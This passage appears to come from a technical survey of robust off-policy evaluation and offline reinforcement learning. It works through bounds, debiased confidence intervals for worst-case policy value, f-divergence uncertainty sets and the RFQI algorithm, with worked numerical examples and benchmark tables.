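With exact weights and unlimited data, the error is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt{\rho})$ times the distance from $Q^\pi$ to the nearest function in the class, measured under $d_\rho$. For $\gamma = \rho = 0.9$, this factor is about 19.5. The bound is small if the class approximates $Q^\pi$ well, whereas a small inherent Bellman error requires the class to approximate the Bellman image of every function in it. Adding functions to the class can tighten this bound but never loosen it.

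In practice, the weights are estimates too. Van der Laan and Kallus show that the error in the weights matters only in combination with the distance from the Bellman image to its projection. If the class is complete, the weights need not be accurate. If it only contains $Q^\pi$, the weight error can have a higher-order effect, depending on the smoothness of the class. The theory requires a convex class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed width.

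van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, supply a way to estimate the weights that does not bring completeness back in. They repeatedly update the ratio of the policy's visits to the data, and project each update onto a class of ratios using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The exact update shrinks this divergence by a factor of $\gamma$. The method needs adequate coverage and a class that contains the true ratio, but the class does not have to contain the intermediate updates.

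The 2025 paper tests the combination on a simulated pole-balancing task with 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error of the estimated value only modestly, from 6.0 to 5.1, but it helped in 44 of the 50 datasets.

Both papers assume a single fixed kernel. The worst-case kernel changes with the current estimate, which complicates an extension to the robust operator. We can still check how far the contraction argument goes with weights from the nominal kernel. Let $W$ be the ratio of an admissible transition probability to the nominal one. Since $W$ lies between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, the product $(\Lambda - W)(W - 1/\Lambda)$ is never negative, and because $W$ averages to one, $\mathbb{E}[W^2] \le \Lambda + 1/\Lambda - 1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the robust operator multiplies the root-mean-square difference between two functions by at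 most

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda + 1/\Lambda - 1}{\rho}}.$$

This is below 1 only for small $\Lambda$. Even with $\rho$ close to 1, $\Lambda$ can be at most about 1.6 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1.15 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Within these limits, occupancy weighting removes the need for robust completeness if the thresholds and weights are exact and the class is convex.

For larger $\Lambda$, one could instead weight the regression by visits under the worst-case kernel. If that kernel were known, the problem would be an ordinary evaluation and the original argument would apply. But finding the kernel requires the robust values and their thresholds, which the regression is supposed to estimate. A method that alternates between estimating the kernel and fitting the values would need a proof that errors in the kernel preserve the contraction.

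## Can the worst-case value of a policy be given a confidence interval?

Robust fitted Q-evaluation produces a Q-function $f$, and the simplest estimate of a policy's worst-case value is the average of $f$ over the starting states. Any error in $f$ at those states carries over to the estimate. For a flexible function class, this error may shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many transitions. The sampling error of an ordinary average shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many.

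The average also doesn't show how large its error is. If every trajectory starts in the same state, the averaged values are identical, even though $f$ may be far off at that state. Refitting on fresh datasets would show how much $f$ varies, but flexible regressions usually reduce variance by adding some bias. The refits would share that bias, so an interval based on their spread could miss the true value almost every time.

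Bennett and colleagues solve this by estimating the error of $f$ from the data and removing it. They multiply values by $1-\gamma$ to put them between 0 and 1, and write $V^-$ for the worst-case value on this scale.

### Correcting the fitted Q-function

Let $d^-$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy visits under the worst-case kernel $U^-$, with later steps discounted. For any function $f$,

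$$V^- - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_1,\pi(s_1))] = \mathbb{E}_{d^-}\left[\mathcal{T}_{U^-}f - f\right],$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $\mathcal{T}_{U^-}$ is the Bellman operator under $U^-$. The error of the simple average is therefore the average Bellman error of $f$ over the worst-case visits.

The records come from a different distribution, $\mu$. The worst-case density ratio $w^-(s,a) = d^-(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ converts one average into the other. If $y_i$ is the robust regression target for transition $i$, computed from $f$ and an estimated threshold, the corrected estimate is

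$$\hat V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_1,\pi(s_1))] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(s_i,a_i)\left(y_i - f(s_i,a_i)\right).$$

Suppose a good state has reward 1 and a bad state has reward 0. There is one action, and the next state is bad with probability 0.2 from either state. With $\Lambda = 2$, the adversary doubles this probability to 0.4. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the process starts in the good state, the true robust values are 6.4 for the good state and 5.4 for the bad one, so $V^- = 0.64$. The worst-case process spends 36 per cent of its discounted time in the bad state, but only 20 per cent of the records are from that state. The density ratio is therefore 1.8 for the bad state and 0.8 for the good one.

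Now suppose the fitted value of the good state is 7.4, which is 1 too high. The simple estimate is then 0.74. On average, the regression target is 0.46 below the fit in the good state and 0.54 above it in the bad state. The weighted correction is $0.64\times(-0.46) + 0.36\times 0.54 = -0.10$. Adding this to the simple estimate gives the correct value, 0.64.

### Estimating the worst-case density ratio

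The density ratio has to balance the flow of visits. The share of discounted time that the worst-case process spends in a state must equal the share from starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states, including itself. In the example, the bad state's share of 0.36 is $0.9 \times 0.4$, since the process never starts there. In general, for every function $g$ of the state and action,

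$$\mathbb{E}[w^-(s,a)\,g(s,a)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[g(s_1,\pi(s_1))] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^-(s,a)\,\xi(s,a,s')\,g(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is the ratio of the worst-case transition probability to the nominal one. If no probability mass is at the threshold, $\xi$ equals $\Lambda$ for next states at or below the threshold and $1/\Lambda$ for those above it.

The algorithm RobustMIL (for minimax indirect learning) looks for a ratio that no test function $g$ can show to be badly out of balance. Let $\Delta_i(g) = \gamma\hat\xi_i\, g(s_i',\pi(s_i')) - g(s_i,a_i)$. RobustMIL then computes

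$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\,\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\left\{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[g(s_1,\pi(s_1))] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(s_i,a_i)\,\Delta_i(g) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i(g)^2\right\}.$$

The last term, with a positive weight $\lambda$, penalises large test functions and can speed up convergence. RobustMIL does not multiply ratios along a trajectory, so it avoids the exploding weights of trajectory reweighting.

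Theorem 4.4 bounds the root-mean-square imbalance of $\hat w$, the amount by which it violates the flow equation. It assumes that the class $\mathcal{W}$ is bounded and contains $w^-$, that $\mathcal{G}$ contains the imbalance of every function in $\mathcal{W}$, and that the difference between the next-state value and its threshold has a continuous distribution with bounded density around zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imbalance is at most of order

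$$\varepsilon_n^{\mathcal{W}} + \|\hat\zeta - \zeta\|_\infty + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}.$$

The first term is a critical radius, and $\zeta(s,a,s') = V^-(s') - \beta(s,a)$ determines which next states count as bad. If the classes satisfy the assumptions only approximately, the bound has two additional approximation-error terms.

The linear dependence on the error in $\zeta$ is too optimistic. Suppose that next states after every action, and the data, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that higher states have higher values, and that the threshold is slightly too high, so it misclassifies 1 per cent of next states. Even with unlimited data and rich classes, RobustMIL finds the density ratio for the wrong kernel, and this ratio is off by about $\gamma(\Lambda - 1/\Lambda) = 1.35$ on that 1 per cent. The root-mean-square error is $1.35\times\sqrt{0.01} = 0.135$, and reducing it tenfold requires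 reducing the threshold error a hundredfold. The proof bounds the average absolute change in the kernel, which is linear in the threshold error, but a root-mean-square bound derived from it scales only with the square root of that error.

### The efficient influence function

The corrected estimate follows from a calculation of how sensitive $V^-$ is to the data distribution. An influence function gives the rate at which a quantity changes when one particular observation becomes slightly more likely. For $V^-$ and a transition $(s,a,s')$, Theorem 5.1 gives

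$$\phi = w^-(s,a)\left\{r + \gamma\left[\frac{V^-(s')}{\Lambda} + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\left(\beta + \frac{1}{\tau}\left(V^-(s')-\beta\right)_-\right)\right] - Q^-(s,a)\right\},$$

where $V^-(s')$ is the unscaled robust value of the next state.

The expression in square brackets is one next state's contribution to the worst-case expectation, with the first part coming from the mean and the second from the lower CVaR. Subtracting $Q^-$ gives the transition's deviation from the worst-case value. Making the transition more likely also shifts the threshold, but a small shift has no first-order effect because the threshold maximises the CVaR formula. The deviation counts each time the worst-case process visits $(s,a)$, and summing the discounted visits gives the factor $w^-$.

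At $\Lambda = 1$, the CVaR part disappears, the worst-case kernel is the nominal one, and the formula becomes $w(s,a)\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)$. Double reinforcement learning, the non-robust estimator in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), is based on this influence function. *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (2021) gives the same estimator for the unscaled value, so it divides the correction by $1-\gamma$.

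Double reinforcement learning is consistent if either the density ratio or the Q-function is estimated consistently. The robust version loses part of this protection because the Q-function also determines which next states count as bad. In the two-state example, suppose the fitted Q-function swaps the order of the values, giving 5.4 to the good state and 6.4 to the bad one. Even with the correct density ratio, the estimate then converges to 0.37 instead of 0.64.

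### When the estimate is normal and efficient

Bennett and colleagues use cross-fitting. They split the data into several parts and compute the correction for each part with functions fitted on the others, so a transition cannot influence the functions used to correct it.

Theorem 5.3 bounds the error of the resulting estimate by a term of order $n^{-1/2}$ plus a term of order

$$r_w\, r_q + r_{q,\infty}^2 + r_{\beta,\infty}^2.$$

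Here $r_w$ is the imbalance of the density ratio, $r_q$ is the root-mean-square error of the Q-function, and $r_{q,\infty}$ and $r_{\beta,\infty}$ are the largest errors of the Q-function and the threshold at any state-action pair. The product is the error that remains when the weights and the Q-function are both slightly wrong. The squares come from misclassified next states, because a small error misclassifies only next states close to the threshold, and each of these adds little error.

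If $r_w$ and $r_q$ go to zero, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and both largest errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, then

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat V - V^-) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi^2].$$

For a large sample, the estimate behaves like an average of $n$ independent terms computed with the true auxiliary functions, so it is approximately normal, centered at the true value with variance $\Sigma/n$.

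The estimator is also efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance. Kallus and Uehara call an estimator regular if its limiting distribution is unaffected by changes to the data distribution that are too small to detect. The result assumes nothing about the form of the transition kernel, so an analyst who knows something about that form could achieve a smaller variance.

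The conditions are more demanding than they look. Bennett and colleagues assume smooth functions to derive the largest error from the root-mean-square error. For functions of $m$ variables with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, a root-mean-square error of $r$ implies a largest error of order $r^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+m)}$. Even if the Q-function converges at the fast rate $n^{-1/2}$ in root mean square, its largest error shrinks at the required rate only when $\alpha$ exceeds $m/2$. If $r$ shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, no amount of smoothness gives the required rate. Because the RobustMIL bound contains a square root, it guarantees only $n^{-1/8}$ for $r_w$ when the error in $\zeta$ shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so $r_q$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$.

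### A one-sided 95 per cent bound

Let $\psi_i$ be the first term of the corrected estimate plus the correction from transition $i$, so that $\hat V$ is the average of the $\psi_i$. The mean squared deviation of the $\psi_i$ estimates $\Sigma$, and dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\psi_i - \hat V)^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i(\psi_i-\hat V)^2}.$$

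This agrees with the formula Bennett and colleagues give. The lower bound is $\hat V - 1.64\,\widehat{\mathrm{se}}$, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.64 standard deviations about 5 per cent of the time.

In the two-state example, $\Sigma$ is about 0.60. With 10,000 transitions, the standard error is 0.0078 and a typical lower bound is 0.627. With 100 transitions, the lower bound would be about 0.51, if the approximation is still good at that size. The value under the nominal kernel is 0.82, so allowing for kernel shift lowers the value by 0.18 at any sample size.

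The bound accounts for sampling error and for every kernel within the chosen $\Lambda$, but not for a deployment kernel outside the set or for hidden variables with memory. The theorem also assumes independent transitions, a bounded density ratio, and a policy fixed in advance. An analyst who computes the bound for many policies on the same data and reports the highest will be too optimistic.

Other work uses an uncertainty set to account for sampling error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes sets built from confidence intervals around the observed transition frequencies, and *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a distributionally robust method to obtain a lower confidence bound on the optimal reward. Bennett and colleagues instead treat sampling error and kernel shift separately, so an analyst can see how much of the conservatism would disappear with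 more data.

### Bounds that stay valid when an auxiliary function is wrong

Bennett and colleagues prove two cases in which a failure makes the estimate too cautious but leaves the lower bound valid. If the Q-function is correct, a wrong threshold can only lower the mean of the regression target, so the correction is zero or negative on average. Their lemma allows any density ratio, but the argument holds only if the ratio is nonnegative, which is true of every function in RobustMIL's class.

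In the second case, the threshold is wrong, but the Q-function exactly solves the Bellman equation with that threshold. The correction then has mean zero, and the Q-function is at or below the true robust Q-function.

A third case follows from the error identity above. If the density ratio is correct, the estimate converges to $V^-$ or less for any Q-function and threshold, because the mean of the regression target never exceeds the Bellman image under $U^-$. The reversed fit, which gave 0.37, is an example. This case is less useful in practice because RobustMIL needs the Q-function and threshold to find the density ratio.

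If the Q-function and the density ratio are both wrong, the estimate can be too high. Suppose the fitted value of the good state is 5.9, which is 0.5 too low, and the correction uses the visits under the nominal kernel. The estimate then converges to 0.73, above the true worst case of 0.64.

These results concern the value to which the estimate converges. The 95 per cent figure still depends on the normal approximation.

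### The synthetic experiment

Bennett and colleagues test the estimator on a control problem whose state is a number between 0 and 5. Lower states give higher rewards, and one of the two actions pushes the state down but slightly reduces the reward. Higher next states are always worse, so the worst-case kernel is known and simulation gives the true worst-case value. The policy under evaluation takes the downward action when the state is at least 2. The policy that generated the data used a cutoff of 1.5 and deviated from that rule 5 per cent of the time.

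Each of the ten replications used 20,000 transitions, half for fitting the auxiliary functions and half for the final estimate. (One passage in the appendix gives 10,000 in total, but its description of the split agrees with 20,000.) The table shows mean squared errors in thousandths, with one standard deviation. The orthogonal estimator is the corrected estimate $\hat V$, and the name means that small errors in the fitted Q-function, threshold and density ratio have only a second-order effect on it.

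| Λ | Average of fitted Q | Density ratio only | Orthogonal estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 ± 0.170 | 2.722 ± 2.266 | 0.005 ± 0.006 |
| 2 | 4.053 ± 1.329 | 3.584 ± 2.311 | 3.244 ± 0.600 |
| 4 | 9.799 ± 5.172 | 13.862 ± 9.228 | 8.721 ± 2.543 |
| 8 | 6.247 ± 3.980 | 52.643 ± 50.839 | 5.713 ± 2.730 |

The orthogonal estimator has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over the fitted Q-function is clear only at $\Lambda = 1$, where its error is almost fifty times smaller. The gap between the two is 1.4 times the spread of the fitted-Q errors at $\Lambda = 1$, 0.6 times at $\Lambda = 2$, 0.2 times at $\Lambda = 4$ and about 0.1 times at $\Lambda = 8$. The density-ratio estimator multiplies each reward by $\hat\xi$, which adds needless noise because the true $\xi$ averages to 1 for each state-action pair.

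The table also suggests that the normal approximation fails in this experiment for $\Lambda$ above 1. At $\Lambda = 2$, the orthogonal estimator's typical error is $\sqrt{0.003244}$, or about 0.057. The squared errors vary by only 0.0006 across replications, which implies that the estimates vary by only about 0.005. The error is therefore mostly bias, about ten times the sampling spread, and an ordinary two-sided 95 per cent interval would almost always miss the true value. The one-sided bound would still hold, since Bennett and colleagues report that the estimates were conservative. They do not report how often any interval covered the true value.

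They also fitted the auxiliary functions five times on each dataset and kept the 80th percentile of the five estimates, because poor fits tended to make the estimates too low. Theorem 5.3 does not cover this step, which raises the estimates.

### The sepsis simulation

The second study uses a simulator of sepsis treatment trained on intensive-care records, with 46 state variables and 24 actions. The reward is 1 for recovery, 0 for death and 0.5 while treatment continues, and a new patient replaces each one who recovers or dies. To represent a risky new candidate, the policy under evaluation had a tenth as much training as the one that generated the data. The table gives the median of five fits on a single dataset of 20,000 transitions and, as a measure of spread, half the distance between their 20th and 80th percentiles.

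| Λ | Average of fitted Q | Density ratio only | Orthogonal estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 ± 0.003 | 0.386 ± 0.087 | 0.532 ± 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.454 ± 0.040 | 0.534 ± 0.141 | 0.515 ± 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.381 ± 0.077 | 0.287 ± 0.106 | 0.338 ± 0.086 |

At $\Lambda = 1$, the true value estimated by simulation is 0.532, with a margin of 0.002. The median orthogonal estimate matches it, while the estimates from the fitted Q-function agree with one another but are too high. For larger $\Lambda$, the true value is unknown. The density-ratio estimate rises from $\Lambda = 1$ to $\Lambda = 2$, but the true worst-case value cannot rise because the uncertainty set at $\Lambda = 2$ contains the one at $\Lambda = 1$.

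Bennett and colleagues conclude that the policy is fairly insensitive to changes at $\Lambda = 2$ but could lead to very high mortality at $\Lambda = 4$. The spreads in the table show how much the result depends on the random start of the optimisation with the data held fixed, so they are not confidence intervals. The transitions are consecutive and therefore dependent, so the standard-error formula would need modification. With 46 state variables, the smoothness argument for Theorem 5.3 would require functions with more than 23 bounded derivatives.

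## How do other uncertainty sets change the algorithm and its guarantees?

The ratio limit applies to each next state separately, so no probability may change by more than a factor $\Lambda$. Much other work on robust reinforcement learning instead limits the total divergence between the new and nominal transition probabilities for each state-action pair. The adversary can then concentrate the changes on the next states where they reduce the return most.

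These worst cases can also be written in terms of nominal expectations, so a learner can still use data from the nominal kernel. The choice of uncertainty set changes the auxiliary function the learner has to estimate, the data it needs and the kinds of environmental change it guards against.

### Three divergences applied to the five values

As before, $W$ is the ratio of a next state's new probability to its nominal probability. An f-divergence is the nominal average of $f(W)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Total variation uses $f(t) = |t-1|/2$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $t\log t$, and the chi-square divergence uses $(t-1)^2$. The uncertainty set contains every kernel whose divergence from the nominal one is at most a radius $\sigma$ at each state-action pair. The two-sided ratio limit also defines an f-divergence set, with $f$ equal to zero between $1/\Lambda$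 and $\Lambda$ and infinite elsewhere.

Panaganti and colleagues give a formula from robust optimisation that covers the whole family. For a next-state value $X$,

$$\inf_{D_f(U,P)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_U[X] = \sup_{\alpha>0,\;b}\left\{b - \alpha\sigma - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{b-X}{\alpha}\right)\right]\right\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{st - f(t)\}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the price of one unit of divergence, and $b$ enforces the condition that probabilities sum to one. The three divergences lead to different worst cases:

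- Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary moves a fraction $\sigma$ from the best next states to the worst one.
- Under a KL limit, the adversary multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-X/\alpha}$. The worst case is the maximum over $\alpha$ of $-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-X/\alpha}] - \alpha\sigma$.
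- Under a chi-square limit, the worst case is the mean minus $\sqrt{\sigma}$ standard deviations, as long as this leaves no probability negative. For a larger radius, it is the maximum over $b$ of $b - \sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(b-X)_+^2]}$, where $(x)_+ = \max(x,0)$.

The table applies each set with radius 0.2 to the five equally likely values from earlier.

| Next-state value | Nominal | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
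|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.321 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.273 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Expected value | 5 | 3.0 | 3.35 | 2.73 |

A radius of 0.2 means something different for each divergence, so the bottom row cannot be used to rank them. A fairer comparison gives each divergence the smallest radius at which its set contains every kernel allowed by the ratio limit at $\Lambda = 2$. These radii are 0.3 for total variation, 0.4 for chi-square and 0.19 for KL, and the worst cases are 2.2, 2.67 and 2.78, compared with 2.9 for the ratio limit. An analyst who believes the ratio limit therefore gets a lower worst-case value by replacing it with one of these divergences.

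### Total variation as a CVaR set

With radius 0.2, the total variation adversary removes the best fifth of outcomes and puts that probability on the lowest value. The remaining four fifths are the worst 80 per cent of outcomes, so the worst case is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\sigma}(X) + \sigma\min X.$$

In the example, the lower CVaR at level 0.8 is $(0+2+5+8)/4 = 3.75$, and $0.8\times3.75 + 0.2\times0 = 3.0$. The ratio limit gave a mixture of the mean and a lower CVaR. The mean is the CVaR at level 1, and the minimum is the limit of the CVaR as the level goes to 0, so both sets give a weighted average of two CVaRs at different levels.

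The minimum here is over all states, including those that the action never leads to in the data. Finding it is impractical when the state space is large, so Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state, which gives no reward and has no exit, such as a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. Its value is zero, and the robust Bellman operator becomes

$$\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{rob}}f(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\sigma}[v(s')].$$

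The factor $1-\sigma$ reduces the effective discount factor to $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, because the adversary can cause failure with probability $\sigma$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the effective discount factor is 0.72, and the horizon falls from 10 steps to about 3.6.

### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), developed by Panaganti and colleagues, learns a policy for this set from a fixed dataset. Computing the CVaR requires finding the best threshold for every state-action pair, and doing this separately for each pair is infeasible in a large state space. RFQI instead fits one function $g(s,a)$ that gives the threshold for every pair. This works because, when $g$ can take any value at each pair, minimising the average loss over the dataset also minimises the loss at every pair.

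Each round has two steps, where $v(s') = \max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')$ comes from the previous Q-function:

1. Choose the dual function $g_k$ in a class $\mathcal{G}$ that minimises the average of $(g(s,a)-v(s'))_+ - (1-\sigma)g(s,a)$ over the data.
2. Fit $f_k$ by least squares to the regression target $r + \gamma\left[(1-\sigma)g_k(s,a) - (g_k(s,a)-v(s'))_+\right]$.

After $K$ rounds, RFQI returns the greedy policy $\pi_K$. Its guarantee requires the fail state, approximate completeness with mean squared error $\varepsilon_c$, and approximate dual realizability. Approximate dual realizability means that for every $f$ in the class, some function in $\mathcal{G}$ has an average loss within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$ of the lowest possible. The stated completeness condition covers only the robust operator, but the proof uses the stronger version described earlier, which covers all thresholds.

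The data must cover every policy under the nominal kernel, but not under the other kernels in the uncertainty set. The total variation adversary can make only the fail state more likely, and the learner already knows that state's value, so errors at other states carry no more weight in the worst case than under the nominal kernel. This is an advantage over the ratio limit, under which a path of $h$ steps can become $\Lambda^h$ times as likely.

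Let $J^-$ be the robust value of a policy and $\pi^\star$ the policy with the highest robust value. If $C$ is the largest ratio of visits to data, the theorem gives, up to constants,

$$J^-(\pi^\star)-J^-(\pi_K) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\gamma^K + C(\sqrt{\varepsilon_c}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}})}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{C}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

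Panaganti and colleagues write $\sqrt{C}$ for the ratio called $C$ here, so their formula appears to have the same square root as the standard bound. The analysis tracks average absolute errors, and bounding such an average under another distribution introduces a factor of $C$. A root-mean-square analysis of the least-squares step would introduce a factor of only $\sqrt{C}$.

The factor $1/\sigma$ is odd because it makes the bound worse as the robust problem approaches the ordinary one. It comes from letting the dual function take values up to $2/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$. The best threshold is a quantile of next-state values, which never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a tighter range for $\mathcal{G}$ would remove the factor.

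The constants are also very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $C = 1$ and a logarithmic term equal to 20, the theorem requires about 2.3 trillion transitions to reduce the statistical term to 1. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it is not useful for choosing a sample size.

### Is learning a dual function different from quantile regression?

For total variation, the two are the same computation. Quantile regression at level $1-\sigma$ minimises the average of $(g-v)_+ + (1-\sigma)(v-g)$, which differs from RFQI's dual loss only by a term without $g$. The fitted function therefore estimates the $(1-\sigma)$-quantile of the next-state value. In the example with five values, this quantile can be any number from 8 to 10, and any of them gives the correct value of 3.0.

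The difference is in how the proofs measure error. Panaganti and colleagues show that an imperfect $g$ lowers the regression mean by an average of exactly $\gamma$ times its excess dual loss. They bound the excess loss by a term of order $n^{-1/2}$ plus $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$. Bennett and colleagues start from the error in the threshold and show that this error enters squared.

The results are compatible because the excess loss and the shortfall derived earlier are both roughly quadratic in the threshold error, so the shortfall is roughly linear in the excess loss.

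The loss-based argument needs weaker assumptions than the quadratic argument. It works when many outcomes share one value, and the learned thresholds do not have to converge. The quadratic argument needs a limit on how much probability lies near the threshold, but it allows the threshold estimates to converge slowly.

Without such a limit, $n^{-1/2}$ is the best possible rate for the excess loss. Suppose next states have value 0 or 1, and the probability of 0 is either $1-\sigma+\epsilon$ or $1-\sigma-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. The best threshold is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and choosing the wrong one gives an excess loss of $\epsilon$. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ transitions.

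### The benchmark tests

Panaganti and colleagues trained RFQI and ordinary fitted Q-iteration on the same data and then changed the simulator. Both methods used neural networks and a discount factor of 0.99. A grid search over radii from 0.2 to 0.6 selected 0.5 for balancing a pole on a cart and for moving a one-legged robot (Hopper), and 0.3 for a two-legged runner (Half-Cheetah).

In the pole-balancing task, RFQI's average return was 75 per cent higher when the simulator had a 40 per cent chance of perturbing each action. It performed about as well as a "soft-robust" method that trains online in several versions of the simulator. The paper also gives these returns for the robots:

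| Robot | Change at test time | Fitted Q-iteration | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | A body parameter changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

The Hopper rows use different datasets. RFQI had no clear advantage when Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness changed, or when Half-Cheetah's damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the data may not have been informative about those parameters.

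These large gains may not come from the mechanism in the theory. The simulators are deterministic, so each state and action has one possible next state, and the CVaR of the next state's value is that value itself. With exact dual functions, RFQI's target is $r + \gamma(1-\sigma)v(s')$, the same as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a smaller discount factor. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the discount factor is 0.495, and a reward seven steps ahead has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. In practice the dual network makes errors, which lower the targets further. Comparing RFQI with ordinary fitted Q-iteration at several discount factors would show how much of the gain comes from the shorter horizon, but both methods used 0.99.

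The theory also covers only some of these tests. If 40 per cent of actions change, the next state stays the same at least 60 per cent of the time, so the total variation distance is at most 0.4 and the new environment is inside the set. A stiffer joint, however, slightly changes almost every next state, so the old and new kernels put their probability on different states. The distance is then 1, and the new environment is outside any set with a radius below 1.

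### Penalties instead of limits

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust ϕ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, let the adversary choose any kernel that keeps impossible next states impossible, but charge it for the divergence. The robust operator becomes

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\inf_U\left\{\mathbb{E}_U[v(s')] + \alpha D_f(U,P)\right\} = r(s,a) + \gamma\sup_b\left\{b - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{b-v(s')}{\alpha}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

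The analyst sets the penalty $\alpha$ for deviating from the nominal model, so the learner has to fit only one dual function, $b(s,a)$. A large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary, non-robust problem, while a small one gives an extremely cautious policy. The algorithm has the same two steps as RFQI, and a single analysis covers the total variation, KL, chi-square and one-sided CVaR sets.

A penalised value is not a guaranteed minimum, because it includes a penalty added to the expected value under the adversary's probabilities. For the five values and a KL penalty coefficient of 5.4, the adversary chooses almost the same probabilities as with a radius of 0.2. The expected value is then 2.73, and the operator adds the penalty of 1.07 and returns 3.8. The same coefficient also implies a different radius at each state-action pair. If all five values were ten times as large, the adversary would choose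 probabilities with a divergence of about 1.5 instead of 0.2.

For total variation with a fail state, the learner can solve the penalised problem by clipping next-state values at $\alpha$, without the dual step. Moving probability from a next state worth $v$ to the fail state lowers the expected value by $v$ per unit and adds a penalty of $\alpha$, so the adversary does it only when $v$ exceeds $\alpha$. The worst case is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\min(v(s'),\alpha)]$, and the best dual function is a known constant. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar relate the two versions by $\alpha = 1/\sigma$, but they are not equivalent. For the five values, $\sigma = 0.2$ gives 3.0 and $\alpha = 5$ gives 3.4.

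For the one-sided CVaR set, using a penalty changes nothing, because the penalty is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it. The dual step is then quantile regression at level $\tau$. For KL, the supremum over $b$ is $-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-v/\alpha}]$, which Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 to avoid fitting a dual function. If one does fit a dual function, an error $e$ in it lowers the dual objective by about $e^2/(2\alpha)$, however next-state values are distributed. Smooth divergences have this advantage over quantile sets, for which probability mass at the threshold can make the loss linear in $e$.

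The error of the learned policy again falls as $n^{-1/2}$, apart from approximation error. For every divergence except total variation, the data must cover all policies under every transition kernel with a divergence of at most $1/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$, where $\alpha$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. Beyond this limit, the penalty would exceed any reduction in value that the adversary could achieve. The KL bound also contains the factor $e^{1/(\alpha(1-\gamma))}$, which for $\gamma = 0.9$ rises from 2.7 at $\alpha = 10$ to about 22,000 at $\alpha = 1$.

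### Dependent data and online learning

The guarantees so far assume independent transitions. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar report that Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a penalised form of Q-learning that learns from a dependent sequence of transitions. The method covers chi-square and other divergences, but it applies only to finite state and action spaces, and the sequence must visit every state-action pair. Its error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

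HyTQ, a second algorithm by Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, combines a fixed dataset with new interaction in the nominal environment. The dataset needs to cover only the best robust policy, because the algorithm collects its own data on the policies it tries. The guarantee also needs structural assumptions about the environment and applies only to total variation. Under the other divergences, the adversary makes some ordinary states more likely, so the analysis would need samples from the worst-case kernel.

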